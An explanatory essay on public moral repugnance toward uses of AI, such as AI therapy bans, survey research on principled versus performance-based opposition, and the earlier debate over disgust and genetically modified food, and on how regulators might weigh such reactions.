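# Public moral repugnance toward AI and its role in legitimate governance

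## What is moral repugnance, and in what ways could it count in government?

Moral repugnance is a strong, immediate sense that a practice is wrong regardless of its results. People have long reported feeling it toward organ sales and human cloning, and many now report it toward some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments are writing rules for those uses, which raises the question of whether they should give this reaction any weight, and if so, what kind. The question belongs partly to psychology and partly to political philosophy.

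Suppose a state regulator must decide whether a company may offer AI in place of human therapists. The system would hold the sessions, judge what is troubling the client and choose the treatment, with no clinician involved. In the company's trials, clients improved as much as they do with a human therapist, for a fraction of the price, and the state has long waiting lists for therapy. Most residents, knowing all this, still say that it is simply wrong to leave a person in distress to a machine, and that no further trial would change their minds.

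The trial results and the majority are assumed, but the decision is real. In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Illinois and six others as of November 2026. California's legislature passed a milder bill, SB 903, which the governor vetoed on 30 September 2026. According to Ibarra's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), it would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that the bill would still have let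 AI score a mental health questionnaire, but only a professional could have interpreted the result.

Illinois legislators did not mention repugnance. They said the Act was meant to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems", and the state's professional regulator also presented it as a protection for patients in IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). Yet the Act contains no test that would allow an AI system to provide therapy, even an excellent one. A reader therefore cannot tell from the Act whether its supporters feared bad therapy or thought that therapy by machine was wrong however good it became, and some supporters may not have considered the question.

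### Repugnance and its neighbours

Disgust is revulsion, primarily at contaminated food and bodies, such as spoiled meat, faeces and other people's fluids. People also report disgust at moral wrongs, but psychologists disagree about whether this feeling is a moral form of disgust, ordinary disgust at some bodily detail of the case, or mostly anger. People also vary in disgust sensitivity, or how easily they are disgusted in general, which psychologists measure by questionnaire.

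Disgust and moral repugnance can occur separately. A mouldy peach is disgusting but wrongs nobody, and a resident may judge an AI therapist deeply wrong without feeling queasy. Genetically modified food is the model case for research on repugnance toward a technology. Because people eat this food, but not software, it would be rash to assume that everything psychologists have learned about it also applies to AI.

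Moralization is the process by which a preference or practical worry becomes a matter of right and wrong. For example, one person may give up meat for their health and another because they think eating animals is wrong. Scott et al. (2016) note in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* that moral vegetarians are typically more disgusted by the idea of eating meat than health vegetarians are. Someone could moralize AI therapy in the same way, at first complaining that chatbots give clumsy advice and later believing that it is shameful for a health service to use them.

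Psychologists call a moral conviction a protected value when the person who holds it says it must not be traded for any amount of something else. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than views about their consequences. If they are right, quantity should matter little, so that one violation is about as bad as ten. It should also matter who does the deed, because the rule forbids people to do it themselves but does not require them to minimise how often it happens. In the therapist case, the protected value might be that a suffering person is owed the attention of another person. Baron and Spranca pointed out that protected values are awkward for government agencies, which usually look for the best balance among competing goods, because citizens who hold such values deny that they can be balanced against anything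 else.

Consequence-insensitive opposition, or absolute opposition, is the stated view that a practice should be prohibited no matter how great its benefits and how small its risks. It is narrower than repugnance because it concerns only what a person says the law should be. Someone might find AI therapy repugnant and still think adults should be free to use it.

Moral repugnance is different from worry about risk, though the two can sound alike in a public meeting. A worried resident says that an AI therapist will miss the signs of a planned suicide, or leak what clients tell it. Whether or not the resident says so, these objections would go away if engineers fixed the fault. Even someone who holds to the precautionary principle, and wants near-certainty of safety before anything new is allowed, has set a standard that evidence could in theory meet. Simon Friis and James Riley, whose work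 is summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, call resistance performance-based if it fades as the technology works better, and principle-based if it does not. They class resistance to AI therapists as principle-based.

Sorting actual remarks into these two kinds takes some care. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) separates cost-benefit reasoning from rule-based reasoning in people's explanations of which uses of AI they would accept, and gives the remark "human interaction is better" as an example of a rule. A good trial could prove the speaker wrong if they meant that clients recover faster with a human therapist, but not if they meant that being heard by a person is part of what therapy is.

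Creepiness is a third kind of reaction. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, describe it as anxiety about whether there is something to fear at all, or about what sort of threat it might be. They observe that a mugger with a gun is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because his victim knows exactly what the danger is. They contrast creepiness with disgust on the same ground, since someone who finds a person disgusting has already reached a clear conclusion. A client might find an AI therapist creepy because it expresses sympathy fluently and the client cannot tell what, if anything, lies behind it. More information could settle that unease, either by reassuring the client or by turning it into plain fear. The residents who call AI therapy simply wrong have an objection that does not depend on missing information.

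### The "no matter the benefits" question

Researchers cannot observe whether a person would turn down every possible benefit, so they ask. Scott et al. used a method borrowed from Baron and Spranca, asking respondents to accept or reject four statements about the genetic engineering of plants and animals. One statement was that the respondent did not oppose the practice. Another was that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The other two, used to test for other marks of a protected value, were that allowing a little of the practice is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. Scott et al. classed opponents who accepted the "no matter" statement as absolutists and those who rejected it as non-absolutists. They set aside respondents who contradicted themselves by saying that they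 did not oppose the practice but that it should be prohibited regardless.

The wording's mention of minor risks is important. Most parents would not accept a serious decline in their child's health for any sum of money, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of protected values. According to *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo trade-offs, refusal becomes notable when people still refuse after the risk has shrunk to almost nothing. A survey that asked only whether great benefits could justify AI therapy would count frightened people together with those who object on principle.

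Another method is to change the facts and see whether people's answers change. Friis and Riley had people judge occupations twice, once with AI as it is now and once with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than humans. Asking only whether something is immoral gives less information. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI, asked whether weapons that kill without human control are morally unacceptable. The paper acknowledges that such questions capture objection on principle but are less suited to testing opposition that depends on results, which would require varying how well the weapons perform or how many civilians they harm.

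So the "no matter" question can separate people who name a condition for changing their minds from people who deny having one, though the denial may not be true. Scott et al. are careful to write that absolutists "profess" to be insensitive to evidence. People lose nothing by being uncompromising in a questionnaire, and Baron and Leshner, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), investigated what sort of challenge leads people to accept a trade they had ruled out. They note that negotiators often profess protected values as a ploy. They doubt that survey respondents are merely posturing, but people can sincerely give an answer they haven't thought through.

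Respondents may also not believe the premise. A sceptical resident asked to imagine an AI therapist with great benefits and minor risks may think that companies always promise this, and answer about the AI therapist they expect to get. The survey would then classify that resident as an absolutist when they are actually worried about risk.

The answer also doesn't show where the conviction came from. Researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) call consequence insensitivity the hallmark of moral conviction as opposed to practical calculation, which is close to true by definition. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they go further and take unchanging views as a sign that opposition comes from moral intuition rather than deliberate reasoning. But a philosopher who had concluded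 after years of thought that only a person can owe another person care would give the same answer as someone who had just recoiled. Researchers have to measure repugnance, or disgust, separately to find out whether an absolutist feels it.

### Evidence, cost and authority

Legitimacy gives a rule or government the right to bind people, including those who disagree. Drivers can have a duty to obey a foolish speed limit set by a legislature, but they have no duty to obey a more sensible one posted by a private citizen. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean the belief that a government has this right, while philosophers usually mean the right itself. If the regulator turns the AI company away, the company will dispute that the regulator has this right. So will the people on the waiting list, who may feel no repugnance and would have to live with a decision based on other people's.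 The regulator owes them an explanation of the role the majority's reaction played in the decision, and it could give three quite different ones.

The regulator might treat repugnance as evidence that something is wrong with the practice. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who opposed human cloning, gave the best-known defence of this approach. The regulator would then want to know what connects the residents' reaction to whatever would make AI therapy wrong. Perhaps they have noticed, without being able to put it into words, that clients are confiding in something that cannot care about them, and that the treatment works only as long as clients half forget this. In that case the reaction is informative, and it may point to a remedy short of a ban, such as a duty to keep reminding clients what they are talking to. If the residents would have recoiled just as strongly from a system with nothing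 wrong with it, because it was new or because of films they had seen, their reaction is no evidence that anything is wrong with this one.

Repugnance can also count as a burden on those who feel it. Residents who believe that their state has abandoned its loneliest people to machines may be distressed for years. Some may avoid treatment for fear that a machine will answer the phone. They bear this burden whether or not they are right. The regulator would estimate how many people are affected, how badly and for how long, and weigh the total against the relief of clients who would otherwise go without help. It would also have reason to reduce the burden, for instance by guaranteeing a human therapist to anyone who asks for one.

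The residents might resent this treatment and take an offer of compensation as an insult, because they said that the practice was wrong, not that it upset them. Absolute objections are also hard to fit into the regulator's calculation. Scott et al. remark that moral absolutists by definition place infinite utility on certain values, and a single infinite entry would outweigh every other figure. An official who counts repugnance as a cost must therefore give it a finite size, which means overruling what the absolutists say about it.

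On the third account, the reaction has authority because it expresses the will of citizens who are entitled to decide. Voters may choose a park over a car park without first proving that the park is the correct choice. If they may likewise choose what kinds of care their state will license, the regulator need not ask where their view came from or how much ignoring it would hurt them. It does need to ask whether a majority may decide this matter, given the interests of clients who want the service, and whether the majority has spoken through a procedure that confers authority. An opinion poll is not such a procedure, because a regulator has only the powers that the legislature delegated, and a survey in which most residents abhor AI therapy does not add to them. The same residents could, however, elect legislators who ban AI therapy.

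Small changes to the case show how the three accounts differ. Suppose psychologists trace the whole reaction to a popular television series. The reaction is then almost worthless as evidence, but the residents are just as distressed and keep all their rights as voters. Or suppose that only one resident in twenty recoils, and that most of them have spent years receiving or giving therapy. A regulator looking for evidence should listen to them closely, though the total distress is small and they have no authority to decide for everyone else. If instead the whole population recoils and then gets used to the system within a year, the distress was real but brief. It is unclear whether people learned that nothing was wrong or just stopped noticing that something was. Any ban they enacted in the meantime stays in force until they repeal it.

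A regulator may let repugnance count in more than one of these ways, but risks counting it twice. If residents voted for a ban partly because AI therapy distresses them, an official who adds their distress to the weight of their vote counts the same grievance twice. The opposite error is to assume that one rebuttal is enough to dismiss repugnance. An official who shows that the reaction is poor evidence must still show that it causes no harm and that a majority may not act on it.

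## How much of the opposition to AI is moral repugnance?

In late 2026 most Americans disapprove of AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In the October poll behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Strong feeling was mostly negative, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. When the Pew Research Center recently asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative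 than positive*, compared five such surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

None of these questions can separate repugnance from other reasons for disapproving of AI. One person might answer "bad for society" because they expect to lose their call centre job, another because they blame a new data centre for their electricity bill, and a third because they think it is wrong for a machine to comfort the dying.

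Practical fears about AI are common. According to ABC News, 73% of Americans see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it will cause human extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes rising concern among the young, who worry about losing jobs to it. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. But people can fear for their jobs and also think some uses of AI are wrong in themselves, so widespread fear doesn't show that repugnance is rare. Some survey answers could also express either fear or repugnance. Of the 62% who see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, some may be predicting a loss of skill and others objecting to a degraded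 way of living.

Asking about a particular field helps only a little in separating moral objections from practical ones. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found 60% uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Yet Americans were generally open to AI doing medical tasks if a human reviewed the results. Someone who thinks AI makes too many mistakes would want that review, and so would someone who thinks only a person may decide how to treat a patient.

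### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

A better way to look for repugnance is to ask people about specific uses of AI and let them say that no benefit would change their minds. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did this in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's latest version contains four studies.

They first measured how much moral language surrounded AI in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much as surrounded genetically modified organisms and vaccines. The headlines reflect how journalists write about AI, and their readers may be calmer or angrier.

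The surveys are more informative. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, and opponents answered the same kinds of questions Scott et al. had asked about genetically modified food. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences, and most also showed the other two marks of a protected value.

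As a rough estimate from these figures, if 44% of people oppose a use and more than half of them oppose it absolutely, absolute opponents make up between 22% and 44% of the public. For a use that only 6% oppose, they make up between 3% and 6%. This assumes that most opponents of each individual use were absolutists, which may not be true. In an early version of the paper, it was true for three of the four uses studied: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

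Absolute opposition is common among people who want a use of AI stopped, but those people are usually a minority. Many of the 57% who call AI bad for society would presumably not ban most of the uses the psychologists asked about.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, so strongly that a single underlying score for each person described the pattern best. Such a score is called a latent factor because it is inferred from the correlations among answers, not observed directly. They interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI, as opposed to a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use.

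The correlations are good evidence that attitudes toward different uses of AI have a common cause, but they don't show what it is. Distrust of the companies that make AI would also lower a person's opinion of both AI art and legal AI. A habit of agreeing with strongly worded statements would do the same to some extent, if the researchers repeated similar statements for each use.

Their last study tests whether people act on the hard line they take in a questionnaire. The researchers went back to earlier participants, some after 75 days and some after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People with higher moralization scores used it less. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, was associated with a 42% fall in use.

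This shows that the earlier answers were more than posturing. Because the survey came first, behaviour in the task cannot have caused the answers, but a third factor could have caused both. For example, people who had always disliked using AI tools might both moralize them and avoid them. The participants were also deciding only whether to use AI themselves, so their choices don't show whether they want to stop other people from using it.

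### Jobs that people would keep from a better machine

Simon Friis and James Riley, the Harvard researchers who distinguish performance-based from principle-based resistance, studied opposition to particular uses of AI. Their survey covered 940 occupations and 2,357 American adults, matched to the census on the main demographic characteristics. Their abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives 23,570 ratings, which works out to ten occupations per person and about 25 raters per occupation.

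The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% with an imagined AI that outperforms humans at lower cost. So for more than a quarter of the occupations, the public no longer opposed automation if AI could do the job better and more cheaply.

To study what remained, Friis and Riley built a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes it as measuring the perception that using AI in some setting is inherently wrong, regardless of the benefits. The scale covers concerns about human dignity, a sense of betrayal, and the view that the use should be off-limits. These are judgments about a practice, and a person could agree with all of them while calm.

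Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Many people therefore share the residents' objection to the AI therapist. Administrative law judges scored 5.62 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks were at the low end, at 2.17. With about 25 raters per occupation, chance could easily explain the order of occupations with similar scores, but not the gap between clergy and file clerks.

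Friis and Riley conclude that about 12% of occupations are categorically off-limits because people find their automation morally repugnant. This is a share of job titles, so it doesn't measure how much of the opposition repugnance explains, how many people object, or how many workers the jobs employ. If the public would accept a superior AI in 58% of occupations and finds it repugnant in 12%, about 30% remain where people neither support automation nor find it especially repugnant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the study, mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as jobs where technical advances alone would not win support.

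People can refuse a better and cheaper AI reactor operator without finding it repugnant. Some participants may not have believed the machine would be better, or may have wanted a person there in case it failed. Others may have been thinking of the workers. Fear for jobs fits badly into the division between performance and principle, because it is a worry about consequences that gets worse as the technology improves. An AI that outperforms bakers at lower cost would put them out of work. So if people still oppose an AI when asked to imagine that it performs better, their opposition is not necessarily on principle.

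Fear of job losses can't explain why people most oppose AI in ministry, childcare and therapy, however. File clerks could lose their jobs too, and people were willing to let AI do that work. Something about ministry, childcare and therapy makes people want a human to do them.

People may reject robot athletes simply because spectators come to see what a human body can do. A machine that runs 100 metres in four seconds does not do a sprinter's job better, and people who object on these grounds have recognised this. Riley makes a similar point about certain products, saying that people care how something was made as well as what it costs. Some objections to AI clergy may be of the same kind, if a machine cannot give a real blessing.

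The opposition is also mostly to AI replacing human workers. According to the same article, 94% of respondents favoured using present-day AI to assist workers, and nearly 96% favoured using the more advanced AI this way. Riley warns that such answers are hypothetical and that people may become less comfortable once automation starts. The survey did not ask participants about automating their own occupations.

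### What sets one use apart from another

Friis and Riley show which jobs people want to keep human. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how acceptable people find a use of AI from the qualities they see in it. They recruited 589 Americans, a sample representative in sex, age and political affiliation, and showed each person 12 of 100 descriptions of ways to use or treat AI. For each description, participants ticked any of five qualities they thought applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The researchers chose these five qualities from 12 candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey.

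The averages covered most of the scale. Thanking an AI assistant scored 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored 1.31. To test their predictions, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 uses, used it to predict the acceptability of the hundredth, and repeated this until every use had been left out once. The five qualities together accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

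That gap of about 22 percentage points is evidence that people judge AI by more than the results they expect from it. But it doesn't measure repugnance, because the extra qualities include dishonesty and reduced accountability. A citizen who asks whom to sue when an AI denies a benefit claim, for example, has a practical complaint.

Of the five, unnaturalness is the closest to repugnance. It had the largest effect in the formula for organisations' uses of AI. Other things equal, a use that everyone called unnatural would score 2.6 points lower than one that nobody called unnatural. A romantic relationship with an AI robot was called unnatural most often, by 97% of respondents. But "unnatural" can also just mean odd, and people accept plenty of things that they call unnatural. For example, 65% called it unnatural for a business to require employees to treat AI systems with professional courtesy,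 yet the average rating for this was 4.45, slightly on the acceptable side.

The 91% figure probably overstates how much the five qualities explain. Participants ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, and someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality listed. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, so that unpopular uses would not look worse just because they had more critics. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial but slightly below the 50% target the researchers had set in advance for their main test.

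In the same check, supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement), agreed moderately about which were more unnatural (0.55), and hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). Opponents may condemn a use because they see no benefit in it, or their condemnation may keep them from seeing any. Either way, when a survey question asks opponents whether they would ban a use "no matter how great the benefits", many of them have to imagine benefits they don't believe in.

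### Differences between people and differences between uses

These findings appear to conflict. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues say that one general sentiment underlies people's attitudes to different uses of AI, and describes them better than separate judgments of risk and benefit do. But Friis and Riley found the public willing to automate filing but not prayer, and Eriksson and colleagues could predict such differences largely from risk and benefit.

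The findings are compatible because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues compared people, while the other two teams compared uses. Suppose Vera rates the acceptability of an AI file clerk at 7, an AI lawyer at 5 and an AI priest at 3, while Tom rates them 5, 3 and 1. Tom is two points harsher every time, so a single number per person is enough to describe how they differ. But they rank the three uses in the same order, and the average ratings of 6, 4 and 2 depend on what the uses are like. From the same ratings, a researcher comparing people would correctly find one general attitude, and a researcher comparing uses would correctly find that acceptability depends on the use.

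Real people's views are less tidy than Vera's and Tom's. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between raters, particular people's reactions to particular uses, and noise. The 91% figure applies to average ratings, in which most of this other variation cancels out, so it doesn't mean that anyone can predict an individual's verdict on AI therapy that accurately.

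The comparison between uses is more helpful to the regulator deciding about AI therapy, because it shows that the public singles out therapy from hundreds of other jobs. Knowing only that some residents judge every kind of AI more harshly than others do would give the regulator no more reason to restrict AI therapy than AI filing.

### Does a fixed view come from the gut?

Moral repugnance is immediate by definition, but most of the evidence so far concerns whether opposition is fixed. Fixed opposition need not come from a gut reaction, though Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues roughly inferred that it did in their earlier abstract. In the four-study version, they write that the answers suggest "moral motives", which is easier to defend because a motive can be moral whether it forms quickly or slowly. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who supervised the first author's doctorate, is blunter.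 Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he describes people with strong opinions about AI that "they sometimes refuse to interrogate".

Some evidence supports Inzlicht. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. If someone objects that legal AI makes mistakes, and then says it should be banned even if it made none, the mistakes were not their whole reason. But they may have thought carefully about the rest of it. Opponents of the death penalty often argue that it fails to deter murder, and many would still oppose it if it did. They mention deterrence because it may persuade people who don't share their principle.

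The single factor doesn't settle the matter either, because a principle can also lead someone to oppose every use of AI. Wholesale condemnation does look more like a feeling than a principle such as "only a person may judge a person", which would rule out AI judges but not AI art. But a novelist who believes that AI companies built their systems by taking writers' and artists' work without consent may refuse chatbots, AI art and legal AI alike, and no gain in performance would answer the complaint. Even if the novelist is mistaken, the objection is about consent, and it would produce the same survey answers as repugnance.

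Fixed opposition looks rarer when researchers let people answer in their own words. For *Why (not) use AI?*, Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 197 people about ten uses of AI, half of them jobs and half personal health tools. Participants said whether each should be developed and why, then completed a sentence about what would reverse their decision. Only about 7% of these answers were classed as "not applicable", a group that includes statements that nothing would change the person's mind. The most common conditions concerned how well the system worked.

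This result should be given less weight because the figure includes supporters as well as opponents, and because people can hardly complete a sentence that ends "should be developed if..." without naming a condition. The "no matter" statement has the opposite bias, since it gives people a firm answer they only have to agree with. The true number of people whose minds nothing could change probably lies between the two figures, and it may not be stable if many people have never considered what would change their minds.

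Mun and colleagues also sorted the reasons people gave. An AI elementary school teacher was the least accepted of the ten uses and drew the most rule-based reasoning, in 30% of responses, against 8% for AI computer support. One participant wrote of telemarketing that "having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral". Across the survey, responses that used rule-based reasoning were more likely to reject the AI use. Even for the schoolteacher, though, 64% of responses weighed costs and benefits. Principle was therefore a minority of the stated reasons even where it was most prominent, but this count probably understates moral conviction, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with moral convictions tend to give practical reasons.

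The main measures in these studies do not capture disgust. Friis and Riley's repugnance scale covers dignity, betrayal and prohibition. Eriksson and colleagues asked about unnaturalness, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about convictions of right and wrong. Mun and colleagues came nearest by coding answers for "purity", a moral concern with contamination and degradation that psychologists often associate with disgust. Purity appeared most often in responses about a tool that suggests healthier versions of favourite foods, at 27%. That tool was one of the best accepted uses in the survey, so the code seems to have picked up talk of food and health rather than revulsion at AI.

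Psychologists have linked scores on disgust questionnaires to attitudes toward transhumanist technologies, which would alter or extend human beings. Those technologies involve the body in a way that an AI judge or lawyer does not. So when Friis and Riley report that people find AI clergy repugnant, it is safest to read "repugnant" as "deeply wrong". It is unknown whether these people also feel physical disgust.

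### Offering a better and better machine

A more demanding test would offer people specific improvements and see who still refuses. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), registered in May, describes an experiment of this kind that plans to recruit 1,500 American adults. Each participant considers either AI judges or autonomous weapons. The system either acts alone or has a human who authorises its decisions or can override them. The registration, last updated on 18 May, contains no results.

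Participants first choose between human decision-making and the AI system with equal outcomes. The researchers then improve the AI by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and by up to 100% for those who still refuse it. They do this separately for performance, cost and equal treatment (or, with weapons, the protection of civilians). The point at which someone accepts the AI is their switching point. Someone who refuses every improvement on every dimension is a "never-switcher". Surveys that cover only principle, like *Beyond Killer Robots*, cannot identify never-switchers.

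The comparison between systems with and without human oversight should help too. If people refuse an autonomous AI judge however fair it is, but accept one that a human can overrule, they object to leaving the decision to a machine, and a legislature could meet that objection without banning the technology. If they refuse both, requiring human review would not satisfy them. Chan and Kurtis will also compare refusals of cheaper AI with refusals of safer or fairer AI. A person might find it insulting to hand criminal trials to a machine to save money, but agree to it if it meant fewer wrongful verdicts.

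To test whether people will give up money for their convictions, the researchers have committed $100 to an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field. Participants may cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double the donation. Keeping it at $100 earns the largest bonus, 75 cents, while doubling it earns nothing. The researchers carry out the choice of only one participant, drawn at random. The stakes are small, but an opponent must give up bonus money to increase the donation.

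The study's "Moral Repugnance Index" will need careful interpretation because its eight items cover vulnerability to cyberattack and the danger of escalation as well as human dignity, accountability and conflict with one's values. The index averages these items, so someone who thinks AI weapons would be easy to hack would score higher on repugnance for that reason alone. Chan and Kurtis also plan to analyse the items individually, which would let them check whether never-switchers are concerned about human dignity or cyberattacks.

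## Was opposition to genetically modified food really a matter of disgust?

Psychologists asked people whether genetically modified (GM) food should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits" long before they asked about AI, and they have argued ever since about how to interpret the answers. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, who put the question to Americans in 2013, thought many of the answers were driven by disgust. Their critics have suggested that people feared harm, found GM food creepy or misunderstood the question.

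Every major scientific body that had examined GM crops considered them no riskier to eat than conventional ones. Yet in a 2015 poll, only 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe, compared with 88% of the members of a large scientific association. Most people also knew little about biotechnology and admitted it. Scott and colleagues argued that strong conviction would accompany little knowledge if many people were applying a moral rule instead of weighing risks.

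The sample matched the American population in age, gender and income. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Of those opponents, 71% were absolutists, or 46% of everyone asked.

The researchers measured disgust in two ways. Respondents read four short scenarios in which someone ate a GM food, such as a tomato with added genes that kept it fresh longer, and rated from 1 to 9 how disgusted and how angry they felt. Absolutists averaged 5.5 for disgust, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Respondents also filled in a 25-item questionnaire on disgust sensitivity, with no items about GM food. Absolutists scored highest on that too, but by smaller margins.

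To check whether disgust simply accompanies any strong moral objection, Scott and colleagues asked the same people about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, which 72% opposed absolutely. Anger rather than disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents of this fishing, the reverse of the result for GM food.

Disgust was a much weaker predictor of which laws people wanted. The researchers asked about five restrictions, including a complete ban on sales, and used regression, a method that estimates how well each of several factors predicts an outcome when the others are held fixed. The coefficient was 0.55 for perceived risk, 0.12 for disgust at the scenarios and only 0.06 for general disgust sensitivity. So if two people saw the same risks and benefits and had the same trust in institutions, but one was a standard deviation more disgusted by the scenarios, that person's support for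 restrictions would on average be 0.12 standard deviations higher.

Scott and colleagues argued that these figures were too low, because disgust may lead people to see risks. When they included this indirect effect, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.34. But they assumed that disgust came before the perception of risk and did not test this.

### Thirty times, or about four?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein believe that moral judgments depend on perceived harm, even when the harm is imaginary. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they reanalysed the same data and concluded that perceived harm predicted judgments about GM food 30 times better than disgust did.

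The estimates come from squaring regression coefficients. Among absolutists, perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.56 and disgust 0.08, which gives about 31% of the variation in support for restrictions for risk and less than 1% for disgust. In the whole sample, the same method gave 24% for risk and 1% for disgust.

The three survey authors replied in the same journal issue that this calculation works only if the predictors are unrelated to each other. Suppose an estate agent predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Larger houses usually have more rooms, so the two measures carry much of the same information. In a regression, each coefficient reflects only what that measure adds once the other is known. If floor area is a slightly better predictor, it may get a large coefficient and the number of rooms one close to zero. Someone who knew only the number of rooms could still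 guess the price fairly well, so the small coefficient doesn't mean that rooms have almost nothing to do with price.

People who found GM food disgusting also tended to think it risky and to feel angry about it. Scott and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.36 between disgust and support for restrictions, which implies that disgust alone accounts for about 13% of the variation in support. Gray and Schein's method attributed 1% to disgust. Scott and colleagues used a technique that divides the overlap between the predictors, and attributed 8% to disgust and 30% to risk, or 3.75 times as much. With anger included, the ratio was 5.4.

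The corrected figure is better, but it still puts perceived risk well ahead of disgust, and it can't show which causes the other. Most of the overlap should be credited to disgust if revulsion makes people imagine dangers, but to fear if the thought of being poisoned makes the food revolting. The technique divides the overlap by a mathematical rule that doesn't depend on which came first.

Gray and Schein also cited a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, which found that making people feel disgusted had no robust effect on their moral judgments. This counts against a general theory that disgust drives morality. But those experiments mostly induced disgust with something unrelated to the act people were judging, and revulsion at GM food itself might affect moral judgment differently.

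Disgust did better at predicting who was an absolutist than at predicting who wanted restrictions. When the original authors compared absolutists with other opponents, disgust had 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk, or twice the weight when anger was included. Gray and Schein had conceded that disgust best predicted which opponents called themselves absolutists, but they didn't believe the label. They called the position "empty absolutism", meaning that people were describing their own minds inaccurately.

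To show why, Gray and Schein asked readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because the practice harms children. They argued that the survey's standard would absurdly classify these people as insensitive to harm.

The original researchers replied that they had exactly this kind of case in mind. An absolutist refuses to trade something away, and may refuse because the harm is so terrible. The researchers are right about the concept, since Baron and Spranca allowed for people with protected values to see harm.

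But this defence weakens the original paper's other claim, that many opponents are "evidence insensitive". Nobody seriously doubts that child prostitution harms children, so evidence could hardly change anyone's mind. People do disagree about whether GM food harms anybody. A person who would refuse any trade-off because they think the food causes cancer might drop the objection on learning that it doesn't.

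Another of Gray and Schein's findings fits this possibility. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions more strongly among absolutists than among other opponents (0.56 against 0.41), although people who follow a rule regardless of consequences should show a weaker link. The original researchers confirmed the pattern but argued that people with strong convictions tend to adjust their factual beliefs to match, so someone who already thinks GM food is wrong will readily believe that it is poisonous. A single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

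A direct test would give absolutists evidence and see whether they changed their minds. Scott and colleagues had tried this in a small pilot. Some people answered the absolutism questions before rating ten arguments for GM food, and others answered them afterwards. Absolute opposition was 35% in the first group and 29% in the second. With 337 people, that gap could be due to chance or to a modest real effect.

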